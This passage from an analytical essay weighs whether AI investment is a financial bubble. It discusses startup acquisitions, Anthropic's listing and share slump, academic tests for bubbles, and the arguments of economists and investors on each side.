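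The investors made almost five times their money on a wrapper with a negative margin because two much larger companies wanted its staff or its product. Their return is poor evidence that wrappers are good businesses, and investors cannot count on such deals. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI lab Inflection and paid a reported $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection's investors got back only a little more than they had put in. When Meta hired researchers from Thinking Machines one at a time, that company's investors got nothing.

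Some startups have failed to find a buyer at a good price. Humane, which made a wearable AI device, had raised more than $230 million. In February 2025 it discontinued the device and sold most of its assets to HP for $116 million. Builder.ai collapsed three months later.

Anthropic's listing has so far brought its backers little cash. Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares on offer, for just under $2 billion, and the rest of the money went to the company. The backers' returns therefore depend mainly on the price at which they eventually sell. The shares opened at $111.50 but were below $76 on November 24, their fourth day of trading, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). A long slump could also pull down the valuations of private AI startups.

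Anthropic was not the only company affected. On November 20, Nvidia and its rival AMD each fell by more than 13%, and Almazora reports that the main American share indexes were down 10% from their October peak. Investors were worried about interest rates, a change of leadership at Nvidia and whether AI spending would pay off soon enough. A fall of that size is painful but common, and doesn't by itself show that a bubble has burst.

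### Three attempts at a diagnosis

Wang and Chen argue that it makes little sense to ask whether "AI" is a bubble, because a chip maker with large profits has little in common with a startup that has none. They divide the industry into layers, including chips, data centres, models, applications and venture-backed startups. For each layer, they propose examining how much of a company's business is really AI, what its future profits are worth, whether its price is rising explosively, how much hype surrounds it, and whether its spending on equipment can pay for itself.

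Under their test for equipment, each year's revenue has to cover the running costs, the wear on the equipment and the return investors require. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, and investors want 10% a year. If the equipment lasts five years, the data centre needs revenue of $4 billion a year ($2 billion for wear, $1 billion for running costs and $1 billion for investors). If new chips make it obsolete after three years, it needs about $5.3 billion a year.

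Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics", mainly in private model companies, applications with thin profits and speculative data centres. They also offer, as a hypothesis for others to test, the idea that bubbles are worse in private companies and applications than among profitable chip makers. They did not run the tests they propose, so this part of their conclusion is an informed opinion rather than a finding.

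The opinion also matters for venture funding because it concerns the companies that venture funds own. But the price tests would be hard to apply to them. A listed share has a new price every few seconds, while a startup may get one a year, from a handful of investors whose shares carry special rights. For startups, Wang and Chen suggest looking instead at the quality of revenue, the need for capital and the risk that the next round will come at a lower valuation.

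Chelikavada and Bennett (2025), in *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles*, asked whether the way scientists cite each other changes before a bubble. They started from influential papers, collected the papers that cited them, then the papers that cited those, and built a network of authors for each year from 1994 to 2001 and from 2017 to 2024. They compared the networks with share indexes and monthly figures on stock-market listings, and used machine learning to see whether patterns from the dot-com years could predict the AI years.

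The dot-com patterns did not carry over to AI, although one group of AI researchers resembled the dot-com scientists in how their influence spread. Chelikavada and Bennett infer that AI is either a new kind of bubble or not a bubble, which leaves the question open. They had only one earlier bubble to learn from, which is very little evidence. They could also collect no more than 200 citing papers for each paper. They point out that few papers have that many citations, but the influential papers they started from are the most likely to.

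The study is only loosely relevant to venture funding. It includes listings of venture-backed companies but not startup funding rounds, and it stops in 2024, before most of the AI boom's money arrived.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge and London Business School estimated a 97% probability of an AI bubble in September 2026, slightly higher than the 94% their method gave for the period before the dot-com crash (described in Wilkins, 2026, *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*). They used language models to score about 468,000 articles on financial markets, from 170 years of *The Economist*, for signs of speculation.

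The researchers warn that the press often "cries wolf", and they try to correct for this by comparing coverage with past coverage. But there were at most a few dozen bubbles in 170 years, and people disagree about which episodes count. That is too few cases to support a figure as precise as 97%. The index also covers financial markets in general, so it can't show whether a particular kind of startup is overpriced.

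### The case on each side

Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told CNN in November 2026 that "it's already a bubble", citing the enormous sums going into AI infrastructure. Jared Bernstein, who took part in the conversation with Krugman and Furman, calls it "probably a bubble". He thinks AI may well transform productivity, but that the industry is spending far more than any plausible forecast of its earnings can justify. When he first argued this in 2025, the big technology companies were mostly spending their own cash. They have since borrowed heavily, which would make a collapse more dangerous.

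Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of Databricks, said in December 2025 that companies worth billions of dollars without any revenue were "clearly a bubble", according to Fortune (2025). Databricks has plenty of revenue and competes with such startups for staff and investors. A lack of revenue also does not prove there is a bubble, since a drug startup can go ten years without sales and still be worth a lot. But a drug startup usually has patents and a known market if the drug works, and many neolabs have neither.

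Some venture investors accept that AI may be a bubble but argue that bubbles are useful. *Top AI investors say maybe it's a bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports on two of them, Cathy Gao of Sapphire Ventures and Steve Jang of Kindred Ventures, under the slogan "bubbles are good for innovation". Both invest in AI companies. William Janeway, a Cambridge economist and veteran investor at Warburg Pincus, has written of "productive bubbles", which pay for new technologies whose returns nobody could have known in advance. Such bubbles can help the economy and still ruin the people who fund them. In the passage that DeLong quotes, Janeway adds that the companies that built the infrastructure went bust.

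Furman gives the best argument for caution in calling something a bubble. In April 2017 he decided that Tesla was a bubble because it was worth more than Ford or General Motors while making fewer than 100,000 cars a year, compared with their roughly 10 million. The shares have since risen by about 2,000%, so even a collapse would be unlikely to prove him right about the 2017 price.

He also argues that a small chance of an enormous success can justify a very high price. If Anthropic had a 5% chance of becoming worth $30 trillion, that chance alone would be worth $1.5 trillion, about its valuation when it listed. Nobody can show that 5% is too high. But only a limited number of rivals can each have a 5% chance of winning the same market, so the argument is much weaker for a leading lab's imitators.
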